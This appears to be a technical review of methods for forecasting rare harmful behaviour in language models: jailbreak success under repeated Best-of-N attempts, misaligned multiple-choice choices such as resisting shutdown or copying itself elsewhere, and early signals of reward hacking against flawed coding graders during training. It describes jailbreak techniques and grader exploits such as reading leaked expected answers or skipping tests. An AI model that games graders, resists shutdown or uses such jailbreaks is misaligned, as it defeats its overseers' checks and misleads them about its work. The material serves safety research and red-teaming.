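*Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of *n* prompts produces the event when each gets one response. To forecast it, a program draws *n* elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for the ordinary part of the distribution and the fitted line for the part beyond the sample. It then uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the event occurs at least once.

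Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce the event. Under the worked example's line, the average elicitation probability over all prompts is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The chance of at least one event is about 1.3% in 10,000 prompts, 12% in 100,000 and 74% in a million. Even in a million prompts, the worst prompt has less than a 10% chance of producing the event. About nine tenths of the average comes from the 0.1% of prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. A sample of 1,000 prompts would contain one such prompt on average, so the aggregate forecast depends almost entirely on the part of the line that extends beyond the sample.

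### Tests on requests for dangerous information

Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing, to write 100,000 prompts meant to extract the answer to each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. They then measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model of each responded. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecast with the results on up to 90,000 others.

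Measuring 100,000 elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of computation. For each question, most of the tests instead calculated the probability that the model would write one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes one pass through the model. The tests of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it, because the probability of the whole sentence is usually tiny. Both substitutes ignore every other way of giving the same answer.

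The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so that 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method performed best on all three, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that its worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a minority were badly wrong, and nothing indicated in advance which ones.

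In forecasts of behaviour frequency, the method's error fell slightly as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, while the baseline's rose. The baseline fits its curve to all the prompts, most of which provide little information about the extreme ones. A moderate error in the extreme scores then causes a very large error in the estimated number of prompts that cross a threshold.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. *Q*(*n*) is the level that each prompt has a 1/*n* chance of exceeding, so at least one of *n* prompts will exceed it about 63% of the time. A perfect estimate of *Q*(*n*) would therefore be too low in about 63% of cases, not the 50% that Jones and colleagues expect of an unbiased method. The method's tendency to overestimate is thus stronger than the comparison with 50% suggests, though in a safety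 test overestimating risk is better than underestimating it.

Both methods became less accurate as the deployment grew, though the Gumbel-tail method did so more gradually. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the Gumbel-tail method's average error rose unevenly from 1.29 orders of magnitude for a deployment of 10,000 prompts to 1.46 for 70,000, then fell to 1.21 for 90,000. The figures for 50,000 prompts or more are based on less data, because a pool of 100,000 prompts contains only one separate set of that size for each question and model.

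A smaller experiment used real repeated sampling, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 prompts. Each prompt got 100 responses, or 500 where hits were scarce, and a response counted as a hit if it contained the key word anywhere. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest value in the evaluation set. In cases where no evaluation prompt had reached 0.5 but a deployment prompt did, the method predicted a value above 0.5 three times in four. These probabilities were much higher than the earlier ones. Values near 0.5 leave much less room for error than a forecast of 10⁻⁹, which can be a thousand times too high or too low, so the small error is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare failures.

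### Misaligned choices and red-teaming budgets

Another test used prompts that were not written as attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up an assistant, for fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, the model answered two-option questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose that option. The 107 questions covered seeking power, self-preservation and the model copying itself or its information elsewhere.

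The Gumbel-tail method's average absolute error for the worst system prompt was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the evaluation set pushed the misaligned option's probability above 0.5, and in those cases the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. For the share of system prompts that make the model choose the misaligned option, the Gumbel-tail method was off by 1.05 orders of magnitude and the baseline by 4.10. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

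Red teams can use these forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget. They can have a cheap model write many attack prompts or an expensive model write fewer, at 10 to 100 times the cost per prompt. The team tries a small sample from each, forecasts the worst-query risk each would reach with the full budget, and picks the model with the higher forecast. Across 223 settings, this method chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better choice. When the actual risks differed by more than two orders of magnitude, it was right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the distance of extrapolation, as would happen if a straight line were used to extend a curve that bends downwards.

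Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation set, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would mean running them. They expect longer forecasts to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But in the worked example, the line predicts 0.45 for the worst of a billion prompts and the normal curve predicts 0.14, and data from 1,000 prompts would hardly distinguish the two. The method gives no error bars. It also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as evaluation prompts, which is false when attackers adapt to the model or users put it to new uses.

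### Predicting unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues tested a forecast without fitting any tail. They took their estimates for the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, 25 per request, put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the rest as prompts that users would send later. If *F*(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

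1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions matched the results on the held-out prompts well at different thresholds.

This is an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set. The held-out set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. Above the highest value in the evaluation set, *F* equals 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new prompts, so the formula can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt already found. The split was also by rewording, not by request, so the evaluation set contained an average of seven or eight versions of each request, and nearly every "unseen" prompt reworded a request already there. Holding out whole requests would have been a harder test.

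The experiment does remove one weakness of the earlier work. It estimates the probability of a harmful answer in any wording, whereas most of the probabilities Jones and colleagues used were for one fixed sentence.

### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also keep asking for one particular answer. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program randomly alters a refused request, for instance by scrambling letters or changing capitals, and tries new versions until one works or it has made *N* attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. Each version therefore has its own elicitation probability, like each of Jones and colleagues'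 prompts, and the program searches for a version with a higher one.

The share of requests answered after *N* attempts, the attack success rate, followed an approximate power law:

−ln(success rate) = *cN*^(−*d*).

When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken. Fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to 10,000 gave forecasts for text that were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

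Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law is surprising. If each attempt at one request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. They confirmed this exponential decline for individual requests. The slower decline appears only in the average across requests, because requests differ in how resistant they are.

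Suppose a third of a benchmark's requests have *p* = 0.1, a third 0.01 and a third 0.001. After 100 attempts on each request, almost all of the first group is broken and 42% of all requests remain unbroken. After 1,000 attempts, almost all of the second group is broken too, and 12% remain. Because the groups run out one after another, the average falls much more gradually than any single group does. By 10,000 attempts the hardest group has almost run out as well, and only 0.0015% of requests remain.

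The slow decline can continue only if some harder requests always remain. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *d* exactly when the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*d*−1). For instance, if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *d* is 1 and the unbroken share after *N* attempts is 1/(*N* + 1). Their account also covers an exception in the earlier data, Llama 3 8B, whose unbroken share fell faster than any power law. Every request in the benchmark broke that model within the sampling budget, so no harder requests remained.

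Forecasts for new prompts and for repeated attempts depend on opposite ends of the same kind of distribution. The highest elicitation probabilities determine the worst prompt among a million, while the lowest determine the share of a benchmark still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. A good fit at one end is therefore not evidence of a good fit at the other.

#### Predicting success from fewer attempts

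Small values of *p* are hard to measure, since a request with *p* = 10⁻⁵ will usually show no success in 1,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of *p* to the whole benchmark, requiring it to put the right share of requests in the range too small to measure, and calculate the power law from the fitted distribution. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with drawing a line through the success rates.

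Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, whose first parameter α becomes the exponent. Their preferred forecast starts from the success rate measured at *n* attempts:

success rate at *N* = 1 − (1 − success rate at *n*) · (*n*/*N*)^α.

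If 60% of attacks succeed within 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts multiplies the 40% failure rate by 10^−0.4, or 0.398, which gives 84% success. When the method predicted success at 1,000 attempts from 100, its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction. Both give 12.04 for a naive baseline. Attack methods differ in α, so their ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

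*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of model, argues that fitting a line on logarithmic axes is statistically flawed, and uses more of its samples on the harder problems. That fits the theory, since those problems determine how the curve continues.

The exponent may not be constant. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models −ln *p* as roughly normal across requests, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent then rises slowly with *N*. By Biroli's formula and fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it is about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. Holding it at 0.5 from 100 attempts onwards would predict that 3.7% of requests remain unbroken at 10,000, while the formula predicts 0.4%. A fixed exponent would therefore make the model look safer than it is, in line with the forecasts that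 Hughes and colleagues found too low.

Biroli fitted his model on 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 responses to each version, then tested it on a separate run of 10,000 versions with one response each. For two Qwen models, the forecast of the unbroken share was off by 0.09 on a log₁₀ scale, a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method's errors were 0.22 and 0.29, or factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Some reports find that the power law eventually changes to an exponential decline. Biroli's explanation is that, in a benchmark of 400 requests, the average follows the hardest request alone once the others have broken, as in the example with three groups. Larger random subsets of his requests followed the power law for longer before departing from it.

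His evidence comes from open models with three to nine billion parameters, and most of it depends on adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. When people checked a sample of the answers that his main judge had flagged for one model, they considered only 14% harmful, compared with 79% for a second, stricter judge. The forecasts stayed accurate with either judge, so the shape of the curve seems fairly robust, but the fitted success rates are not rates of real harm.

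All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. An attacker who uses each failure to write a better prompt changes the distribution of *p*, and Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks from his model.

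## Estimating exploit rates while a model is being trained

The forecasts for large deployments assume a finished model, whose elicitation probabilities stay fixed. During reinforcement learning, every update changes these probabilities, so a developer would like to know that an exploit is becoming more likely before it appears in ordinary rollouts. In a study of early indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI tested whether importance sampling can give that warning.

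The study aimed to estimate an exploit's probability accurately while the exploit is still too rare to count in samples. An easier goal was to use the trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to predict which exploits the model will learn, even if each estimate is badly wrong.

### Coding problems with flawed graders

EleutherAI's test set, djinn, contains about 1,200 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a sound grader and a grader with one deliberate flaw, which depends on the exploit type. The flawed grader may leave the expected answers where the submitted program can read them, accept a verdict from the program itself, or skip the tests under some condition. A rollout counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed grader and fails the sound one, so the study needs no judge model.

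Two features of the problems raise the exploit rate. EleutherAI kept only problems that another model, DeepSeek V3, had failed to solve, so they are hard to solve honestly. It also put a hint about the flaw into every problem statement, disguised as something like a debugging log or a note on how the evaluation works. The measured rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would exploit an ordinary coding environment.

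The study did not use reinforcement learning, although that was the original plan. An earlier EleutherAI post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reports many attempts to use reinforcement learning to train 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models on these problems. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

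Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, gave clearer results. After training on examples of 13 exploit types, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, exploited the graders about 25% of the time on 13 other types without being told to. Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time. Both models succeeded about 35% of the time when the prompt asked for exploits, so they differed in how often they exploited the graders unprompted. EleutherAI chose GPT-OSS-20B for the later study, fine-tuned it on exploits, and followed it through eight checkpoints numbered from 1 to 228.

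### Reasoning interpolation

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. EleutherAI assumed that a rare exploit most often begins with reasoning about how to exploit the problem. A good proposal distribution would then supply openings of such reasoning that the model might plausibly have written itself. Reasoning interpolation produces them in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on coding problems followed directly by exploit solutions, with no reasoning in between.
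2. Give the donor the problems and let it write both reasoning and a solution.
3. Keep the reasoning that led to an exploit, and cut it off after the first few words. EleutherAI tried lengths from five words upwards.
4. Put these words at the start of the studied model's reasoning on the same problem, and let that model write the rest.
5. If the result is an exploit, count it with the weight *p*(prefix)/*q*(prefix), where *p* is the prefix's probability under the studied model and *q* its probability under the donor.

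The estimated exploit rate for a problem type is the average of the weighted results, first over the attempts on each problem and then over the problems of that type. Only the prefix contributes to the weight, as with Angell and colleagues' early switch back to the target model.

Suppose the donor opens with a certain five-word phrase once in 100 attempts and the studied model does so once in a million. The weight is 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. If the studied model produces an exploit after 4% of such openings, this opening contributes 10⁻⁶ × 0.04 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ to its exploit rate.

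The donor's training contains no reasoning, so its reasoning should still resemble the original model's, but it leads to different conclusions. With reasoning switched on, the donor still exploited the grader in about 34% of cases, and the intention was generally explicit in its reasoning.

### Estimates against measured rates

EleutherAI checked the estimates by sampling the model directly, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints and three attempts per problem at the last three, where exploits were common.

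| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
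| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The estimates come close to the true rates only once exploits are common enough to count directly. At checkpoint 1, the measured rate is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts. But that uncertainty is less than a factor of ten in either direction, far too small to explain the 97,000-fold gap between the estimate and the measured rate.

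Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the measured exploit rate rose by half, while the estimate fell a thousandfold. Each early estimate came from one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights, because EleutherAI generated only one to three completions for each combination of problem, checkpoint and prefix length. Short prefixes gave higher estimates when they produced any exploits, but at the early checkpoints sometimes only longer prefixes produced any.

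The last three estimates are above 1, so they can't be probabilities. An average of weighted hits can exceed 1 when a few weights are large. With exact weights and enough samples, the average could not stay above 1, so these values must come from sampling noise or errors in the weights. One known error is that EleutherAI kept only prefixes from donor attempts that ended in an exploit, but used the donor's overall probability for each prefix instead of its probability among those attempts. On the problems it checked, this changed the weights by a factor between 0.78 and 1.24, which is too little to turn a true value below 1 into 1.4.

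Four of the more complicated exploit types never appeared in direct sampling before checkpoint 25. The method looks better on these, with an estimate of 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ at checkpoint 25 against a measured 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. But the group contains only 62 problems with 64 attempts each, so the measured rate corresponds to about four exploits. At the next checkpoint the estimate was again five times too low. Direct sampling found no exploits in about 4,000 attempts at each earlier checkpoint, which shows only that the rate was below roughly 8 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates there were 1.7 × 10⁻¹², 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, all below that bound, so we can't tell which of them, if any, was right.

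### Exploits that start from ordinary reasoning

EleutherAI looked for the cause in the exploits that direct sampling had found. It searched the reasoning in each one for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and noted how far in the first such word appeared.

| Checkpoint | Exploits found | With no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
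| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

At the first checkpoints, most exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code that passed the flawed grader. The prefixes, however, all came from a donor that stated its intention to exploit the grader, often within the first four words. The model rarely reached exploits that way yet, so the prefixes left out its main route, which is the missed-route failure of importance sampling. By checkpoint 44, exploit words were common in the model's own reasoning, and the estimate was off by a factor of only 5.5.

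On this reading, the early estimates may be roughly right about how often the model commits an exploit it intended from the start. A developer who wants to know how often the grader will reward a wrong program also needs to count the cases where the model had no such intention at the start.

The word search is crude, since a model could reason its way to returning the leaked answer without using any of the listed words, and four exploits are a tiny sample. Still, the traces suggest that at least some of the eight exploit types can happen by accident. EleutherAI had set aside two other types that often arise from poor code, because it considered these eight to require deliberate reasoning about the flaw.

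EleutherAI concludes that developers can't use its method to train a model to make its most probable exploits less likely while they are still rare, because the prefixes routinely fail to reproduce those exploits.

### Predicting from the trend

The second goal was to predict which exploit types would eventually pass a rate of 10%. For each type, EleutherAI fitted a straight line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints against the logarithm of the checkpoint number, and used the slope as a score. It then calculated the AUC (called AUROC in the earlier section on logit extrapolation), which here is the probability that a type that later passed 10% has a larger slope than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

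The test had 16 cases. The six positives were exploit types whose rates passed 10% in the model trained on exploits. The ten negatives were two types that stayed below 10% in that model and eight cases from control training on unrelated data, where exploits never became common. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three.

Six positives and ten negatives make 60 pairs, and 48 of them compare a type from the exploit-trained model with a control case. A score that only detected whether a model had been trained on exploits, and ordered the eight types within that model at random, would get all 48 of those pairs right and on average half of the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90. The first result is no better than that.

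The perfect score with three checkpoints is some evidence on the harder comparison, because all six positives had to rank above both hard negatives. A random ordering of the eight types has a 1 in 28 chance of doing that. This is encouraging, but it is a single result with only two hard negatives, and EleutherAI says that two cases are too few to draw confident conclusions. It also chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and did not try others.

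The controls were also easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to exploits. Both kinds of training data in the exploit experiments were coding problems with an exploitable grader, in the same style and format, while the control data differed in all these respects. EleutherAI also trained a second control model on "misaligned" benchmark data, which mainly made the model more likely to refuse questions.

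There is also some doubt about which data the exploit-trained model was trained on. The post says it was trained on the 14 training types, which do not overlap with the test types. But the post's description of the training settings names the test split of 611 problems, and the stated 1.9 passes through the data by step 282, at four problems per step, fits 611 problems and not the 674 in the training split. If the model was trained directly on the tested exploits, their later appearance involved less generalization than the post claims and was even easier to predict.

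Supervised fine-tuning also differs from the case that matters, reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, every batch contains exploits, so their probability climbs smoothly whether or not the model would ever have produced one itself. Reinforcement learning rewards only the exploits the model produces, so their probability may stay flat for a long time and then jump. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning partly because its learning curve was much more predictable, and a curve's early slope is most informative when the curve is predictable. Fine-tuning also allowed many more experiments.

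The published comparison omits an obvious baseline, the slope of the exploit rate measured by direct sampling. That rate was already nonzero at checkpoint 1 and was ten times higher at checkpoint 6. Direct sampling took 64 attempts per problem, far more than the one to three that reasoning interpolation used for each prefix length, but including this baseline would have shown whether reasoning interpolation adds any information beyond the early rise in the measured rate.

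### Other sources of prefixes

EleutherAI tried three alternatives. The first used Qwen 3 8B, which is from another model family, as the donor. The second gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem and an example of a successful exploit, and asked it to write plausible reasoning towards the exploit. The third used no prefixes and measured the probability the model assigned to example exploits placed directly after the prompt. The prefix columns in the table describe checkpoint 1, where the model exploited the grader in 0.03% of ordinary attempts.

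| Method | Log-probability of a 5-word prefix | Exploits after 5 words | Exploits after 100 words | AUC, two checkpoints | AUC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | 18.6% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another family | −44.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning written by Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |

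A log-probability of −15.8 corresponds to about one chance in seven million, and −44.5 to about one in 20 billion billion. The two donors' five-word openings led to exploits about equally often, but the model would almost never have written the foreign ones itself. Claude's five-word openings were less foreign than the Qwen donor's, yet rarely led to an exploit.

The Qwen comparison is a little unfair. Qwen's reasoning usually didn't reach the exploit until halfway through or later, so prefixes had to exceed 1,000 words to steer the model, and weights over that many words were useless. EleutherAI therefore started each Qwen prefix at the first sign of exploit reasoning. These prefixes begin with text from the middle of an argument, which probably explains some of their low probability.

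EleutherAI left out what it considers a strong baseline, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write prefixes that are both probable and likely to produce exploits. It suggests starting this training from the donor, whose prefixes already have both properties to some degree. Chowdhury, Schwettman and Steinhardt have trained a similar agent to write natural prompts that elicit prohibited behaviour. Better prefixes would still miss accidental exploits if the search rewarded only reasoning that mentions exploiting.

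The post also compares its approach with the gradient-based importance samplers ITGIS and MHIS, which it credits to Roger and Grosse (2025) instead of Wu and Hilton (2024). The comparison is still sound, because those methods search for prompts that trigger a single output token, and it isn't clear how to apply a token's gradient to an event that consists of a whole program written after long reasoning.

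### Asking the model about its grader

A signal measured during training is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small reinforcement-learning runs with a planted exploit, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model earned hidden reward for using a word such as "silver". The variance of the hidden reward within a batch peaked within two steps of the point where half the responses contained the word. This is nearly guaranteed for a yes-or-no reward, because its variance *h*(1 − *h*) is largest when the rate *h* is one half. The peak therefore shows that the exploit is taking over but gives no advance warning.

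Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a signal, PRIME, that precedes reward hacking by about 40 steps. It measures how well the model understands the difference between what its grader checks and what the task requires. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems. The grader was an incomplete test program with three known flaws, and a complete set of tests, not used in training, gave the true score. They counted a rollout as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 with the flawed grader and below 0.1 with the complete tests.

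At each checkpoint they showed the model the same fixed collection of hacks and asked three questions about each one:

- Does this program solve the task?
- Would a limited grader accept it?
- Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task?

Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three answers got at least 4. The models' verdicts matched those of human annotators at least 91% of the time in a random audit of 100 examples per question.

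The scores on the three questions passed a threshold of 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103, in the order listed. The combined score reached 0.35 near step 124. Hacking stayed at or above 25% of rollouts from about step 164 and later levelled off around 65%. By then the share of programs that passed the complete tests had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the curves, and say that nearby values give the same order.

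To see whether the score helps predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate predicts, they took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, sorted them by both the score and the current hack rate, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

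A checkpoint that rarely hacked but scored high later hacked more often than one that scored low but was already hacking 15% to 30% of the time. This is a stronger test than EleutherAI's because the hacking and non-hacking checkpoints came from the same kind of run.

However, the comparison holds the current hack rate fixed but not the training step, and the score rises with the step. If hacking takes off near step 164 in most runs of this recipe, a checkpoint at step 145 is close to take-off whatever the model answers, and it will also tend to have a high score. Comparing runs at the same step would settle whether those with higher scores hack sooner. Nearby checkpoints in one run also resemble each other, so 200 of them contain much less information than 200 separate runs would.

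The score also doesn't cover the rare events that EleutherAI was interested in. A hack rate of 1% is easy to count in a thousand rollouts, and "below 5%" includes every rate from that down to one in a billion. The 40-step lead is measured against frequent hacking. In the paper's illustrative example, the model already submits an exploit at step 40, long before the score crosses its threshold.

The model's descriptions of that early exploit fit EleutherAI's traces. At step 40 they present the program as a correct solution, at step 80 they are uncertain, and at step 140 they state that the program doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. Over the fixed collection of hacks, the share described as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, and the share acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. In both studies, exploits appear before openly deliberate reasoning about them.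 Beigi and colleagues also found that about a third of the exploit mechanisms the model could explain when asked did not appear in its written reasoning, which is a reason for caution about word searches.

### Knowing the exploit and using it

The PRIME score measures an ability, which can stay high even when the model is unlikely to use it. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when it hacked about 40% of the time, and continued training with the complete tests as the reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they brought back the flawed grader after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. For those 80 steps, the score was a false alarm if read as a forecast of the current run, but an accurate warning of what would happen if a flaw reappeared.

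The score is also a poor guide to hacking rates across different models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of the smaller models, 0.82, and hacked 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. A low score did go with a low rate at the bottom of the range, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time.

Other copies continued training with two of the three flaws repaired. Sixty steps later, 85% to 91% of all hacks used the remaining flaw. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. This is the closest the study comes to predicting which exploit a run will settle on, but the models were already hacking when they were copied, and each copy had only one known flaw left.

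Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same abilities in the model's activations. They built a direction for each of the three by comparing high-scoring with low-scoring examples, a method similar to the one Angell and colleagues used for refusal. The activation signals appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, a few steps before the corresponding answers. Removing all three directions while the model worked cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and left its accuracy on ordinary coding almost unchanged, at 0.59 against 0.61. But it also caused more ordinary failures, so they don't offer it as a fix.

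The early signal in the activations is of limited use in a new training run. Beigi and colleagues computed the directions at step 200, after hacking had become common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer at step 22 of a new run would not have them. They could come from an earlier run of the same recipe, but only if directions carry over between runs, which these results don't establish. Similarly, the fixed collection of questions has to contain hacks of the kind the model will find, and reasoning interpolation needs examples of the exploits to train its donor. Neither method gives a signal for an exploit that nobody has thought of, except by generalizing from known ones.

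## Predicting which strategies a reinforcement-learning run will find

It is cheaper to fix a grader before a reinforcement-learning run than during it, so a developer would like to know in advance which exploits the run is likely to learn. A forecast of this kind has five steps:

1. List the strategies that could earn reward, including exploits.
2. Estimate each strategy's starting probability in the environments where it could work.
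3. Multiply that probability by the number of rollouts in the run, and from the expected number of hits calculate the chance of at least one.
4. Model what training does to the strategy once it has earned reward.
5. Repeat the estimates at checkpoints, because every update changes the probabilities.

The methods for estimating rare outputs belong to step 2. How accurate they need to be depends on steps 3 and 4.

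### The first hit

If the policy stayed fixed, a strategy of probability *p* would appear *Np* times on average in a run of *N* rollouts, and the chance of it appearing at least once would be about 1 − exp(−*Np*).

At its first checkpoint, EleutherAI had two values of *p* for the same set of exploits. Its importance-sampling estimate was 3.0 × 10⁻⁹, which implies 0.15 expected hits in a run of 50 million rollouts and a 14% chance of at least one. The rate it measured by direct sampling was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which implies about 14,500 hits in the same run, with the first expected after about 3,400 rollouts. A developer who had only the importance-sampling estimate would probably have judged the run safe.

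In a run of this size, any strategy with a probability above about 6 × 10⁻⁸ has at least a 95% chance of appearing. A test of 10,000 rollouts with no hits rules out only probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a limit 5,000 times higher. A strategy with a probability between these limits will almost certainly appear in the run, but the test could easily have missed it.

### A model with two strategies

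A policy that samples a strategy once may not adopt it, and whether it does depends heavily on how training responds. Suppose a policy has only two strategies, an honest one and an exploit that earns *D* more reward. The exploit has probability *p*, and training adjusts its log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The average reward is a constant plus *pD*, so its slope with respect to *z* is *Dp*(1 − *p*).

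Plain gradient ascent moves *z* at a rate equal to this slope:

d*z*/d*t* = *Dp*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is tiny, it grows slowly, because a rare strategy contributes little to the average reward. Integrating from the starting probability *p* to one half gives a time of about 1/(*pD*).

Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much the distribution over strategies changes. This divides the slope by *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves

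d*z*/d*t* = *D*.

The log-odds now grow at a constant rate, so the probability reaches one half after a time of about ln(1/*p*)/*D*. The table gives both times for *D* = 1, in arbitrary units of training time.

| Starting probability | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 108 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 10,017 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | about 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | about 100,000,000 |

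An error in step 2 also matters much more under plain gradients than under natural gradients. An estimate that is 97,000 times too low, like EleutherAI's, makes the predicted time 97,000 times too long under plain gradients but only 2.4 times too long under natural gradients.

Both formulas describe average updates, but a real run cannot reinforce a strategy until a rollout uses it. With 256 rollouts per step, a strategy with probability 10⁻⁶ takes about 3,900 steps on average to first appear, whichever rule applies afterwards.

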